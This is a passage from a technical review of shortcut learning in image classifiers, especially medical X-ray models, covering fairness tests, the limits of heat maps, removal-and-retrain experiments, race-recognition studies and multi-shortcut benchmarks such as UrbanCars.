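where *η* is the size of the step, each L is the loss for one output, and *λ* is the chosen factor. A positive *λ* pushes the shared layers to encode age. A *λ* of zero gives the ordinary classifier. A negative *λ* reverses the age gradient, so the shared layers change in whatever direction makes age harder to predict.

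The researchers measured fairness using separation. They fitted curves to show how the chance of a positive prediction changes with age, with one curve for patients who have effusion and another for those who do not. Separation is the average absolute slope of the two curves. It is 0 when neither error rate changes with age. A separation of 0.01 corresponds to a change of about 10.5% in the odds of a positive prediction per decade of age.

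The researchers then ran the test on three versions of the training data. In the original version, patients with effusion were on average 3.1 years older than those without. They made the biased version by preferentially dropping older patients without effusion and younger patients with it, which widened the gap to 11.2 years. They made the balanced version by dropping patients so that the ages roughly matched. A negative correlation in the table means networks with a larger age error, and so a weaker encoding of age, were fairer.

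| Training data | Age gap | Correlation between age error and separation | p-value | Average AUC for effusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.224 | 0.016 | 0.882 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | −0.668 | below 0.001 | 0.901 |
| Balanced | close to 0 | 0.116 | 0.22 | 0.883 |

The test detected a shortcut where the researchers had created a strong one, and found none where they had removed the age difference. The biased data produced both the highest AUC and the least fair networks. Reversing the age gradient roughly halved the separation of the networks trained on biased data and reduced their performance only slightly, but it did not make them as fair as the networks trained on balanced data.

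Brown and colleagues also found a shortcut when they tested whether race affected the detection of enlarged hearts. Some of the altered networks were fairer than the original and performed just as well. In a test on acne, patients with the condition were on average 18.6 years younger than other patients, and the network encoded age strongly and missed more acne in older people. But fairness did not change significantly with the encoding of age (correlation −0.177, p = 0.075), so the researchers concluded that shortcut learning was probably not the main cause of the disparity. However, the correlation in the original effusion data was only slightly stronger, at −0.224, so there is little evidence that the two cases really differ. The acne test may also have been too weak to detect a small effect.

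The test can give misleading results for several reasons. If changing *λ* barely alters the encoding, the correlation means little, so the investigator has to check that the networks cover most of the range between the two limits in step 1. Small patient groups make the fairness measure noisy. Reversing the gradient may also damage features that the classifier needs to recognise the disease, and a fairness measure that mostly follows overall performance would then change because of that damage rather than because the encoding changed. The test requires a record of the attribute and many rounds of training, and it indicates whether a shortcut is present but not how much harm it does.

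It also defines a shortcut more narrowly, as an effect of the attribute that harms fairness without considerably improving performance. This definition suits age, which can be a legitimate clue to disease, but any reliance on a scanner or hospital marker may be unacceptable.

### Why heat maps are weak evidence

Heat maps are popular because they need neither new images nor retraining. Software typically makes one by calculating how much the classifier's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Experiments with planted shortcuts cast doubt on inferring that a classifier relies on a hospital tag because the map highlights the tag, or that it is sound because the map highlights the lungs.

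Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted three signals (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background) in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They first tested which networks relied on a signal by adding it to clean images and counting how often the prediction switched to the class that the signal had accompanied in training. They treated networks that switched more than 85% of the time as relying on the signal and used those that switched less than 10% of the time as the comparison.

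The researchers then compared heat maps from four methods with an ideal map that highlighted only the planted signal. On their similarity scale, identical images score 1 and unrelated images score close to 0. For hand X-rays with a tag, the maps scored between 0.65 and 0.81 when the network relied on the tag, and still scored between 0.46 and 0.61 when it did not. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence of reliance, since a heat map can highlight a tag that has almost no effect on the decision. All four methods performed poorly on the blur. Zhang and colleagues found that sharpness and contrast can act as shortcuts in real X-rays, and such properties have no particular location for a heat map to highlight.

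Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate whether a dog classifier was ready for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For classifiers that relied on a planted signal, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with heat maps, whether or not the researchers had warned participants about possible shortcuts. The maps made people more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the classifier. The median fell below 3 only among participants who had been warned and used a different tool, which measures the influence of a concept the user names in advance.

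*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) answered that some explanation methods may be able to detect shortcuts that nobody suspected. More recent tests have not made heat maps look more dependable. Chapagai and colleagues used 303,768 decisions by each of their two networks to test whether a heat map concentrated on the chest indicated that a positive prediction was correct. At the training hospital, the AUC for telling correct from wrong predictions this way was 0.484 for one network and 0.524 for the other, close to guessing. The network's own confidence gave 0.646 and 0.660. In Hanoi, the map was somewhat informative for the first network, with an AUC of 0.618, but the relationship ran in the opposite direction from the weak one at the training hospital. A rule combining the map with confidence, fitted at the training hospital, therefore did worse in Hanoi than confidence alone.

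The maps in this study changed completely when the researchers replaced the final weights with random ones, so they did depend on what the networks had learned, but they still failed to identify errors. The study examined real mistakes rather than planted shortcuts, and mistakes are an imperfect sign of shortcut use because a classifier can make them for other reasons and a shortcut can also produce correct answers. Still, the results undermine the idea that a plausible map makes an individual prediction trustworthy.

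Training can improve a classifier's heat maps without much improving the classifier. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added a coloured square, a particular background or a colour cast as a shortcut to the label. Some of their training methods penalised the network when its heat map extended beyond the clothing. These methods raised the share of the map that fell on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy on images where the shortcut no longer matched the label rose by at most 1.6 points. Training on pictures of the clothing alone raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points. It worked best for the square and the background and less well for the colour cast, which also covers the clothing.

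Heat maps may be more useful when averaged over a whole test set, as *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* proposes. The method uses the averaged maps to rank image regions by importance for three networks: the classifier being tested, one trained on balanced data, and one trained to predict the confounder. If the tested classifier relies on the confounder, its ranking should resemble the confounder network's more closely than the balanced classifier's ranking does. In tests on face photographs, chest X-rays and brain scans, the correlations between rankings reflected how strongly the confounder was tied to the label in the training data. The method can point to a region even when nobody can see the cue, but it still requires a record of the confounder. A similar ranking could also arise because the disease and the confounder affect the same part of the body. DeGrave and colleagues'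 approach deals with that problem by treating the highlighted region as a possible shortcut and then editing it.

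## Removing a known confounder and retraining

Researchers use a removal test to measure how well a classifier can learn a task without a known confounder. They take the confounder out of the training data, or break its link with the label, then retrain the classifier and compare performance. Editing an X-ray, by contrast, shows only how an already trained classifier responds to one feature.

### How to run the test

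1. Train a baseline classifier on the original data and record its AUC on a fixed set of test images.
2. Remove the confounder by restricting the data to one of its values, by matching or reweighting the groups, or by deleting the feature from the images.
3. Train a new classifier from the same start as the baseline, with the same initial weights, settings and number of weight updates. Continuing from the baseline's finished weights would carry over whatever it had already learned about the confounder.
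4. Train a control classifier from the same start on a dataset that has lost the same number of images at random.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 with several random draws and starting points, and compare all the classifiers on the same test images.

The control is needed because removing a confounder can discard much of the data. The invented two-hospital dataset had two groups of 450 images and two groups of 50. Restricting it to hospital A leaves 500 images, only 50 of them healthy, so a fair control would also have 450 diseased and 50 healthy images, drawn without regard to hospital. Matching keeps equal numbers from all four groups, which leaves only 200 images. A classifier trained on a fifth of the data will usually do worse whether or not the baseline used a shortcut.

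Reweighting keeps every image but changes how much each one counts in the loss. To make hospital and label independent, each image gets the weight

P(label) × P(hospital) / P(label and hospital)

The weight is 0.25 / 0.45, or about 0.56, for each image in the two common groups and 0.25 / 0.05, or 5, for each image in the two rare groups. The 100 rare images therefore account for half the total weight. By the usual formula for effective sample size, the 1,000 weighted images provide about as much statistical information as 360 equally weighted ones. A suitable control is to shuffle the same weights among images with the same label.

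Deleting the feature, such as by painting over the metal token in the corner of an X-ray, loses no images, so it needs a different control than removing whole images does. Researchers can paint over a patch of the same size elsewhere in the image. DeGrave and colleagues used a similar control when they swapped random patches. Deletion is practical only when researchers know where the feature is.

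The choice of test images matters as much as the control. When Clark and colleagues balanced the watermark across their cat and dog images, they in effect ran a removal test without losing any images. The AUC fell slightly on test images with the original imbalance but rose by 0.10 on test images where half of each species carried the watermark, so both results are worth reporting.

### Testing the old classifier instead

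Many studies skip the retraining and test the original classifier on altered images. This measures how much that classifier depends on the feature, but not whether a new classifier could learn the task without it.

Suppose a classifier's AUC falls from 0.80 to 0.60 when someone covers the metal token, but a new classifier trained on covered images reaches 0.79. The drop suggests that the old classifier relied on the token. The new classifier's score shows that a classifier can do almost as well without it, though perhaps by using another cue that the old one neglected. Both results are needed, because someone could wrongly conclude from the drop alone that the token was indispensable, or from the new score alone that the old classifier never used it.

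A classifier trained on unaltered images can fail on altered ones simply because they look unfamiliar. If it has never seen a black rectangle, for example, it may fail because of the rectangle rather than because of what the rectangle hides. Retraining on the altered images avoids this problem. Another solution is to leave the images intact and choose a test set in which the confounder no longer predicts the label, but this still tests the original classifier rather than a retrained one.

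### What a difference of 0.05 shows

In a hypothetical removal test, the baseline classifier has an AUC of 0.80. A classifier retrained on images matched by hospital scores 0.74, while one retrained after removing the same number of images at random scores 0.79. All three are tested on the same images, which have the original mixture of hospitals.

The random loss accounts for about 0.01 of the total drop of 0.06, which leaves about 0.05 for the matching. If the difference holds up over repeated runs, it is evidence that the link between hospital and disease had been helping the classifier on this mixture of patients.

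The reliability of a difference in AUC depends partly on the size of the test set. With 100 diseased and 100 healthy images, an AUC of 0.79 has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.06. With 1,000 of each, the margin is about ±0.02. Scores from the same images tend to rise and fall together, so researchers should calculate the uncertainty of the difference itself. They should also check how much the AUC varies between controls that use different random subsets. If the controls range from 0.74 to 0.82, a single control at 0.79 is a poor basis for comparison.

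Even a reliable drop of 0.05 after retraining does not measure how heavily the baseline relied on the hospital. The retrained classifier may have partly compensated by using other cues, in which case the baseline relied on the hospital more than the drop suggests. Matching can also change the patient population. If the only healthy patients left from hospital A are unusually old, some of the drop may come from that change. The drop also does not predict how much performance would fall at a third hospital, where the old association might disappear or reverse.

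The remaining 0.74 is still well above guessing, but the test doesn't show where it comes from.

### When performance survives removal

The removal may have been incomplete. Matching on the scanner's manufacturer leaves differences between that manufacturer's scanner models, and matching on age in 20-year bands leaves age differences within each band. Researchers can check a deletion by training a new probe on the processed images to see whether it still recovers the confounder. They can check a match by tabulating the confounder against the label again, using finer categories. A probe alone is not enough to check a match, because matching removes only the hospital's association with the disease and leaves signs of the hospital in each image.

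The retrained classifier may also rely on another shortcut, either a new one or one it was already using. Researchers can look for one by balancing several candidate features together, editing the images, or testing at a site where the remaining candidates are no longer correlated with the label. Removing candidates one at a time can miss a pair that substitute for each other, because the classifier can use whichever one remains.

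The last possibility is that the classifier has learned a real sign of the disease. Ruling out the known confounders does not establish this, since nobody can list every confounder. The evidence would be stronger if the score changed when someone edited only the sign, if covering the relevant anatomy and retraining lowered performance more than covering other regions did, and if the classifier worked at unrelated hospitals when judged against a more reliable diagnosis than the original labels. These explanations can all be partly true of the same classifier.

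### Hip fractures: performance collapsed

Badgeley and colleagues tested how much their fracture classifier depended on variables such as scanner model, which their probes could identify perfectly from a hip X-ray. Without retraining the classifier, they kept all 207 test images with a fracture and chose about the same number without one, matching these controls to the fracture cases on progressively more variables.

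| Controls matched on | Test images | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|---|
| Full test set, no selection | 5,970 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random choice) | 416 | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 405 | 0.76 |
| All patient variables | 416 | 0.67 |
| Patient and hospital variables | 411 | 0.52 |

Shrinking the test set at random hardly affected the AUC. Matching on age and sex also made little difference, so stopping there would have missed the problem. When the researchers also matched on symptoms, body-mass index and hospital variables such as the scanner and the priority of the order, the AUC was indistinguishable from guessing (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58).

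Half the patients in the last row still had a fracture. A classifier that could detect fractures should have ranked them above the others, even though the patients were otherwise similar. Its failure to do so is strong evidence that it had learned very little about fractures beyond what it could infer from the matched variables. The hospital variables alone predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89, and adding the image features did not improve on that.

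The result leaves open whether a network could learn to detect fractures without these variables. Testing this would have required training a new classifier on matched images. Only 572 of the 17,587 training images showed a fracture, so one-to-one matching would have left about 1,144 images. A control classifier trained on a random sample of the same size would therefore have been essential.

The classifier was also unusually simple. The researchers shrank each X-ray to 299×299 pixels, passed it through a network pretrained on everyday photographs, and compressed the network's 2,048 output features into ten numbers that preserved 68% of the variation between images. Scanner model was the best predictor of eight of the ten. Because the compression did not take fractures into account, it may have discarded a thin fracture line while keeping the large differences between scanners. The labels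 were imperfect too, because software had extracted them from radiologists' notes, and a fracture mentioned in the notes might not be visible in every image.

Badgeley and colleagues also applied their matching to predictions from an earlier, stronger hip-fracture network by Gale and colleagues in Australia, again without retraining it. The AUC was 0.99 with both random and fully matched controls. That network had about twice as many training images, and 12% of its X-rays showed a fracture, compared with 3% in New York. It also used a close-up of the hip at 1,024×1,024 pixels. The Australian records had fewer variables to match on, so the comparison is not quite even, but the result rules out any general conclusion that fracture detection depends on confounders.

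A classifier's reliance on recorded variables also matters when a doctor already knows them. Badgeley and colleagues simulated a doctor who treats the classifier's score and the patient's details as independent evidence. Combining the two this way gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.79 for the patient's details alone and 0.86 for a model trained on the image and the details together. The doctor did slightly worse than the joint model because the doctor counted some of the evidence twice.

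### Race: performance survived

Networks trained to recognise a patient's self-reported race gave the opposite result. Here race is the label, and the possible confounders include body build, age, disease and equipment. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, used several collections, including MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital, CheXpert from Stanford, and chest X-rays from Emory University. Their networks recognised race from chest X-rays with AUCs above 0.95, although radiologists do not generally think this is possible. Networks trained on one collection had AUCs between 0.91 and 0.98 on the others.

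The researchers first checked how well the recorded confounders could predict race without the images. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build gave 0.65. Both are far below the image networks' AUCs, so these records cannot explain most of the networks' performance. But this test did not remove the confounders from the images, and a recorded diagnosis or body-mass index is much cruder than what an X-ray shows.

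The researchers also ran many tests that altered the images or restricted the patients. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier preprint of the study, specifies which tests involved retraining. The table combines results from both versions.

| Change | Retrained? | AUC for race |
|---|---|---|
| One hospital, or one type of equipment | yes | described as robust |
| One body-mass group at a time | yes | 0.89–0.98 |
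| Only X-rays with no reported disease | yes | 0.91–0.95 |
| Bright pixels clipped, to hide bone density | yes | 0.96 (Boston), 0.95 (Stanford) |
| Fine detail filtered out | yes | high until the images were very blurred |
| Coarse structure filtered out | yes | high even with no visible anatomy |
| One of nine patches blanked | yes | 0.90–0.91 |
| Only one of nine patches kept | yes | 0.60–0.88 |
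| Noise added | no | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blur added | no | 0.64–0.72 |
| Regions highlighted by heat maps covered | no | 0.67 or above |

The single-hospital and single-machine tests removed a confounder by restricting the training data to one source, so differences between hospitals or machines could not have helped the networks. Differences in how staff used the same machine would have remained. The main article does not give the AUCs, so a reader cannot tell from it how large any drop was.

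In the bone-density test, the researchers capped the brightest pixels at 60% of full intensity and trained new networks on the altered images. Bone is bright on an X-ray, so the cap should have hidden differences in its density. The new networks still recognised Black patients with AUCs of 0.96 and 0.95. However, the researchers could not check how much bone information remained, so the networks could still have been using it.

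The filters worked on spatial frequencies. A low-pass filter keeps broad shapes and discards fine texture, and a high-pass filter does the reverse. Retrained networks kept a high AUC after low-pass filtering until the filter left only a circle about ten units across at the centre of the frequency plot. They also did well after high-pass filtering had removed a circle 100 units across, by which point the radiologists could not tell that the picture was an X-ray. The signal is therefore in both coarse and fine detail, which makes a single, narrow cause less likely, although a difference in equipment could affect both.

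Blurring is a kind of low-pass filtering, so comparing results from the two helps show why retraining matters. The old network scored only 0.64 to 0.72 on blurred test images, whereas networks trained on low-pass images performed well until the degradation was severe. The researchers did not match the strength of the two treatments, so the gap does not cleanly measure what retraining adds. Still, the old network's lower score is poor evidence that blurring removed the information about race.

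In their patch tests, Gichoya and colleagues divided each X-ray into a 3×3 grid. Blanking any one square and retraining left an AUC of 0.90 or 0.91 for telling White patients from others, so no single square was necessary. When they kept only one square and enlarged it, squares from the top row gave AUCs of 0.87 to 0.88, the middle row 0.81 to 0.82, and the bottom row 0.60 to 0.75. They describe one square as nearly as good as the whole image in most cases, which is fair for the top row but overstated for the others. A property of the whole image, such as contrast, could account for these results, but a metal token or letter in one corner cannot.

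The article's summary table lists one exception to this pattern, an AUC of 0.75 for a network trained on a dataset with equal disease distribution. The main text does not discuss it. Balancing may have discarded many images, and without a random control we cannot tell how much of the apparently substantial drop in AUC comes from the smaller dataset. Networks trained only on X-rays with no reported disease scored between 0.91 and 0.95, which suggests that recorded disease was not the main source of the signal.

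### How much a confounder can contribute

In a later study of heart ultrasound, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) trained networks to tell White from non-White patients. They kept the data the same size and changed only how closely race was associated with sex or age. With no association, the networks were barely better than guessing. As the association approached 100%, where, for example, all the White patients were men and all the others women, the AUC approached 0.85, about the same as when the networks predicted sex or age directly. Across all experiments, the AUC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85.

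The high scores presumably came from test images with the same skew, because a network that recognised only sex would do no better than guessing if race and sex were unrelated there. The experiment shows that a confounder can supply nearly all of a network's apparent ability to recognise race, but not that sex did so in the original data, where the imbalance was small (58.5% of the White patients and 54.1% of the Black patients were men). Matching on sex lowered the AUC only from 0.59 to 0.57.

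Other confounders could account for the rest. Recorded illnesses such as heart failure and diabetes predicted race with an AUC of 0.62, similar to the AUC from the images. In Gichoya and colleagues' chest X-rays, by contrast, the recorded confounders gave an AUC of 0.65 and the images more than 0.95. Duffy and colleagues therefore caution against extending their result to other kinds of medical image.

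Bachina, Garin and colleagues (2023), in *Not So Black and White*, tried something similar with chest X-rays but changed only the test set. They trained a network on the Stanford collection and tested it on Boston images with different mixtures of race and sex. Its AUC for race fell from about 0.93 to 0.87 between the two extreme mixtures, and to about 0.85 when they varied age instead of sex. The network's scores evidently depended on features related to sex and age. The researchers suggest that confounders may be the primary explanation for race prediction, but an AUC of 0.85 in the worst mixture leaves most of the network's ability unexplained. Because they did not retrain the network, the study also cannot show how well a network could learn to recognise race from balanced data.

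### Lotter's partial explanation

Gichoya and colleagues argued that equipment and procedure were not the explanation, partly because the Boston and Stanford collections had imaged patients in the same places by the same processes, "presumably independently of race". Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, examined this kind of assumption in two widely used chest X-ray collections. The technical settings used to take and process the images influenced networks' predictions of a patient's race, and this partly reflected biases in the original clinical data. Two patients can therefore be imaged at the same hospital, or even on the same machine, and still have X-rays that differ for non-medical reasons.

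Lotter then adjusted a diagnostic model for the observed differences, using a calibration method that did not require the patient's race or other demographic details. This reduced a known underdiagnosis bias, in which the model wrongly declared patients healthy more often in some groups than in others. The method is useful in practice because a hospital could apply it without deciding how to record or use race. But the observed differences explain only part of the race signal, and Lotter notes that many other factors probably contribute to both race prediction and bias.

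In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude that non-biological confounders largely drive race prediction from X-rays. They trained a network to tell White, Black and Asian patients apart, with about 75% accuracy. They then used an AI system to describe how X-rays the network had confidently classified as White differed from those it had confidently classified as Asian. Most of the differences concerned medical devices, procedures or how normal the lungs looked. For example, the system found more implanted drug-delivery ports in the White group. However, Shen and colleagues did not remove any of these features and retrain the network, so the features are only candidates for what it used. On a benchmark with known answers, the system's top suggestion was right only 47% of the time.

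The source of the signal may also depend on the kind of scan. In magnetic resonance images of the heart, *An investigation into the causes of race bias* found that networks could still predict race accurately after the researchers removed the heart from the images. The networks did less well on images cropped tightly around the heart. Heat maps highlighted fat under the skin and image artefacts. Because fat is part of the body and artefacts come from the imaging, locating the signal outside the heart does not show whether it is biological or technical. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) examines whether pre-processing can weaken the signal in chest X-rays.

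Later work on diagnostic errors supports Lotter's focus on calibration but suggests that some important causes remain. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) compares 117 chest X-ray models in the Boston and Stanford collections. When the researchers compared patients within each hospital, the false-positive rate (the share of patients without a condition whom the model flags as having it) differed significantly by race in 114 models. When they also held the X-ray view and age band constant, the rate still differed significantly in 88. View and age may explain some of the difference, but the number of models could also have fallen because dividing patients into smaller groups makes real differences harder to detect.

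None of the 117 models showed a significant race difference in AUC, but the test could have missed real differences. With all three variables held constant, a difference typically had to exceed about 0.14 to count as significant. False-positive rates did differ by race, which still suggests that the cut-off is responsible. If one group's scores are higher overall, a shared cut-off will flag more of its healthy patients even when the model ranks patients equally well within every group.

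### Recognising race and using it to diagnose

None of the race-recognition experiments shows that a diagnostic model uses race. The networks learned to predict race because researchers trained them to. Banerjee and colleagues also trained a network to detect disease, froze it, and fitted a new final layer to predict race. The AUCs were 0.80 for Asian patients, 0.86 for Black patients and 0.84 for White patients. The diagnostic network therefore encoded race, but this experiment did not test whether its diagnoses depended on it. The published article remarks that models appear to use their ability to recognize race to produce different health outcomes, but its experiments did not test this.

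In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a removal test on features instead of images. They used six pretrained networks to extract features from 230,697 X-rays. For each of 24 patient characteristics, they fitted a linear model of how the features varied with the characteristic and subtracted the result from the features. They then refitted a simple classifier for each of ten findings, such as fluid in the lungs or an enlarged heart, and measured how much its AUC dropped.

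| Characteristic | AUC for reading it from the features | Average drop in AUC for the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | below 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was harder to predict from the features than sex or race, but removing it reduced the classifiers' performance at least ten times as much. The strength of a characteristic's association with the finding explained about half the variation in these drops, and was a better guide to their size than how easily the characteristic could be predicted from the features. Simply tabulating each variable against the label can therefore help decide which removal tests to run first.

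Kim and colleagues checked whether the drop for race was small because the removal was incomplete. After the subtraction, a more flexible probe could still recover race with an AUC of 0.91 and sex with 0.97, because the subtraction had removed only what a linear model could detect. The researchers therefore repeated the test for five characteristics with a non-linear removal method, using the removal of random directions from the features as a control. Race and sex again had the smallest effects, about a fifth of that for heart failure, but not zero. The networks stayed frozen throughout, so the study does not show what they would have learned if retrained without the race signal.

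Removing race also did not fix the performance gaps between racial groups. Across nine networks, the average gap in AUC between groups was 0.069, far larger than the 0.0015 drop from removing race. Kim and colleagues found that the gap followed differences in how common each finding was in each group. MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* describes a different pattern, in which the models best at predicting demographics had the largest fairness gaps, though some other difference between the models could explain this correlation. Some diagnostic models may still use race as a shortcut. Brown and colleagues found evidence of this for enlarged hearts by varying how strongly the same kind of network encoded race, which is a more direct test than comparing models that differ in many other ways.

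## Why another shortcut takes over

When developers remove one shortcut and retrain, the new classifier often relies on another. Each training update changes the weights in a direction that lowers the loss quickly at that moment, so the network learns an easy cue early. Once that cue gives the right answer for most images, the loss is low and further updates do little to teach the network harder features. Without that cue, the loss stays high until the network learns other features that correlate with the label, and the easiest of those may be another shortcut.

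### Two cues and one gradient

The two invented hospitals can show this in numbers. Suppose a classifier has only two inputs. The hospital input *h* is +3 for hospital A and −3 for hospital B. The disease input *d* is +1 if the X-ray shows a sign of disease and −1 if it doesn't. The hospital input is larger because a bright metal token stands out more than a faint shadow. As before, the hospital matches the label on 90% of images and the sign on 85%, and their errors are unrelated. The classifier computes a score

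*z* = *w*ₕ*h* + *w*_d *d*

and converts it to a probability of disease. If the label *y* is +1 for diseased and −1 for healthy, the loss on one image is log(1 + e^(−*yz*)). One training step then changes the weights by

Δ*w*ₕ = *η* × average of (1 − *p*)*yh*

Δ*w*_d = *η* × average of (1 − *p*)*yd*

where *η* is the step size and *p* is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. An image that the classifier already gets right with confidence has a 1 − *p* close to zero, so it hardly moves either weight.

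Both weights start at zero, so *p* is 0.5 for every image. The average of *yh* is 3 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 2.4, and the average of *yd* is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7. Because *p* is 0.5, the push on each weight is half the corresponding average, or 1.2 for the hospital and 0.35 for the sign. The hospital input is also three times as large, so its contribution to the score grows about ten times as fast as the sign's.

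Soon the classifier is 90% sure of whichever label the hospital predicts. For simplicity, we assume the sign's weight is still zero. Now 1 − *p* is 0.1 on the 900 images where the hospital matches the label and 0.9 on the 100 where it doesn't, so the average is 0.18. The push on the sign's weight has fallen to 0.7 × 0.18 = 0.126, about a third of what it was, and half of it comes from the 100 exceptions. If the hospital matched the label 99% of the time and the classifier became 99% sure, the push would fall to 0.014, or 4% of its starting value.

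In a classifier this simple, the delay is temporary. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) proves that with unlimited data and enough training, each independent cue's contribution eventually depends only on its own reliability. The sign contributes ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73 to the score whether or not the hospital is available, still less than the hospital's 2.20.

The delay can persist in a neural network, which also has to construct its features from the pixels. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed a two-layer network trained on examples whose label depended on whether two input values differed, so neither value alone was informative. A third value matched the label in almost every example. They proved that the network learns the third value first, exponentially fast, and that its success on most examples then suppresses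 learning of the real rule. With about as much data as the network would need to learn that rule without the shortcut, its accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut matches the label and 0% on those where it doesn't.

The proof assumes that exceptions become vanishingly rare as the number of inputs grows. When the exceptions are a fixed share of the data, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the real rule too, without forgetting the shortcut. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes a similar sequence in ordinary classifiers, which first fit the majority with the shortcut and then overfit the exceptions. Overfitting would explain why Sagawa and colleagues' networks got nearly every rare training image right but still failed on new ones.

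### UrbanCars: two shortcuts in one picture

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that most research on removing shortcuts had assumed there was only one. They built a dataset with two, called UrbanCars. Each picture has a car in the centre, and the task is to classify it as "urban", such as a sedan, or "country", such as a truck. The background (such as an alley or a forest road) matches the type of car in 95% of the training images, and so does an object pasted on the right (such as a fire hydrant or a cow). Each matches independently of the other, so both match in 90.25% of the images, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%, or about 20 of the 8,000 training images.

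The test images contain every combination of car, background and object equally often. Li and colleagues measured how much accuracy fell, compared with the usual mixture, when the background, the object or both did not match the car. They then tested methods that use shortcut labels to reweight or resample groups of images, but gave some of these methods labels for only one of the two shortcuts.

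| Training method | Shortcuts on record | Accuracy on the usual mixture (%) | Drop, background mismatched | Drop, object mismatched | Drop, both mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | 97.6 | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Reweighting | background | 96.0 | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Resampling | background | 92.6 | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Reweighting | object | 95.7 | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Resampling | object | 93.1 | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
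| Reweighting | both | 91.6 | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Drops are in percentage points, and a negative drop is a gain. Every method that worked on one shortcut made the classifier do worse when the other was mismatched. Resampling by object nearly eliminated the drop for the object but quadrupled the drop for the background.

Methods that guess the shortcut without a record of it had the same problem. EIIL, for example, infers the groups from a briefly trained network. When that network had made one pass through the training images, EIIL cut the background drop to 4.2 points but raised the object drop to 24.7. With two passes, the background drop was 21.5 points and the object drop was 6.8. Li and colleagues traced this reversal to the order in which a standard network learns the cues. After one pass, the network's predictions matched the background on 82.6% of the balanced validation images,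 the object on 60.6%, and the car on only about 55%, where guessing would give 50%. After two passes, they matched the background and the object on about 71% each.

### Why the other gap widens

Li and colleagues interpreted the wider gaps as a sign of greater reliance on the remaining shortcut. Alavi's linear model offers another possible explanation. A shortcut that is right 95% of the time adds ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 to the score for the correct label when it matches the car and subtracts 2.94 when it doesn't. Suppose the car itself adds 1.73.

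| Test image | Both shortcuts in use | Background no longer in use |
|---|---|---|
| Only the object mismatched | 1.73 + 2.94 − 2.94 = 1.73, right | 1.73 − 2.94 = −1.21, wrong |
| Both mismatched | 1.73 − 2.94 − 2.94 = −4.15, wrong | 1.73 − 2.94 = −1.21, wrong |

The object has the same weight in both columns. The classifier now fails on the first image because the background no longer offsets the misleading object. A wider gap therefore does not prove that the classifier relies more on the other shortcut. The hardest images, in which both shortcuts are mismatched, are now closer to being classified correctly. The drop for those images also shrank in every row of Li and colleagues' results.

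Alavi tested the idea on networks that sorted cats from dogs in images with four planted shortcuts: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Making a shortcut random lowered accuracy by an average of 32.7 points on images where it had matched the label and another active shortcut had not. The linear rule, applied to each image, predicted the size of the changes with a correlation of 0.85. Losing the first shortcut's support therefore accounts for much of the effect, though some networks may also learn the remaining shortcut more strongly. Accuracy also fell by 8.5 points in groups where the theory predicted no change, mostly because the network had relied on the shortcuts to correctly classify images whose animal it could not recognise.

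With eight planted shortcuts, changing one at a time rarely changed the network's answer because the others made up for it. A test that counted changed answers found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while measuring the change in score revealed all eight. Investigators who edit one suspected feature should therefore record the change in score as well as the answer.

### A watermark that suggests "carton"

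Li and colleagues also found an accidental shortcut in ImageNet. Many training photographs in the "carton" category (cardboard boxes) have a translucent watermark in Chinese characters, apparently from manufacturers' websites, but none of the carton photographs in the validation set do. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, correctly classified 48% of those validation photographs, compared with 76% across all categories.

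To measure how much models relied on the watermark, Li and colleagues laid a similar one over every validation image. ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points. Across the models they tested, overall accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points. The watermark had this effect even when its wording differed from that in the training images. Models trained on billions of web images were also affected, though less, and the researchers found the same kind of watermark in one of the web collections.

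They then froze ResNet-50's features and retrained its last layer on images altered to weaken one shortcut. Adding random watermarks cut the watermark's effect on overall accuracy from 25.4 points to 5.8. Repainting the images in other textures made the network less dependent on texture, but the watermark then raised carton accuracy by 36 points instead of 30. This is weaker evidence of a trade-off than UrbanCars provides. The validation set has only 50 cartons, so the six-point increase amounts to three images, and the watermark's effect on overall accuracy barely changed, from 25.4 points to 25.9.

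### Remedies on the same tests

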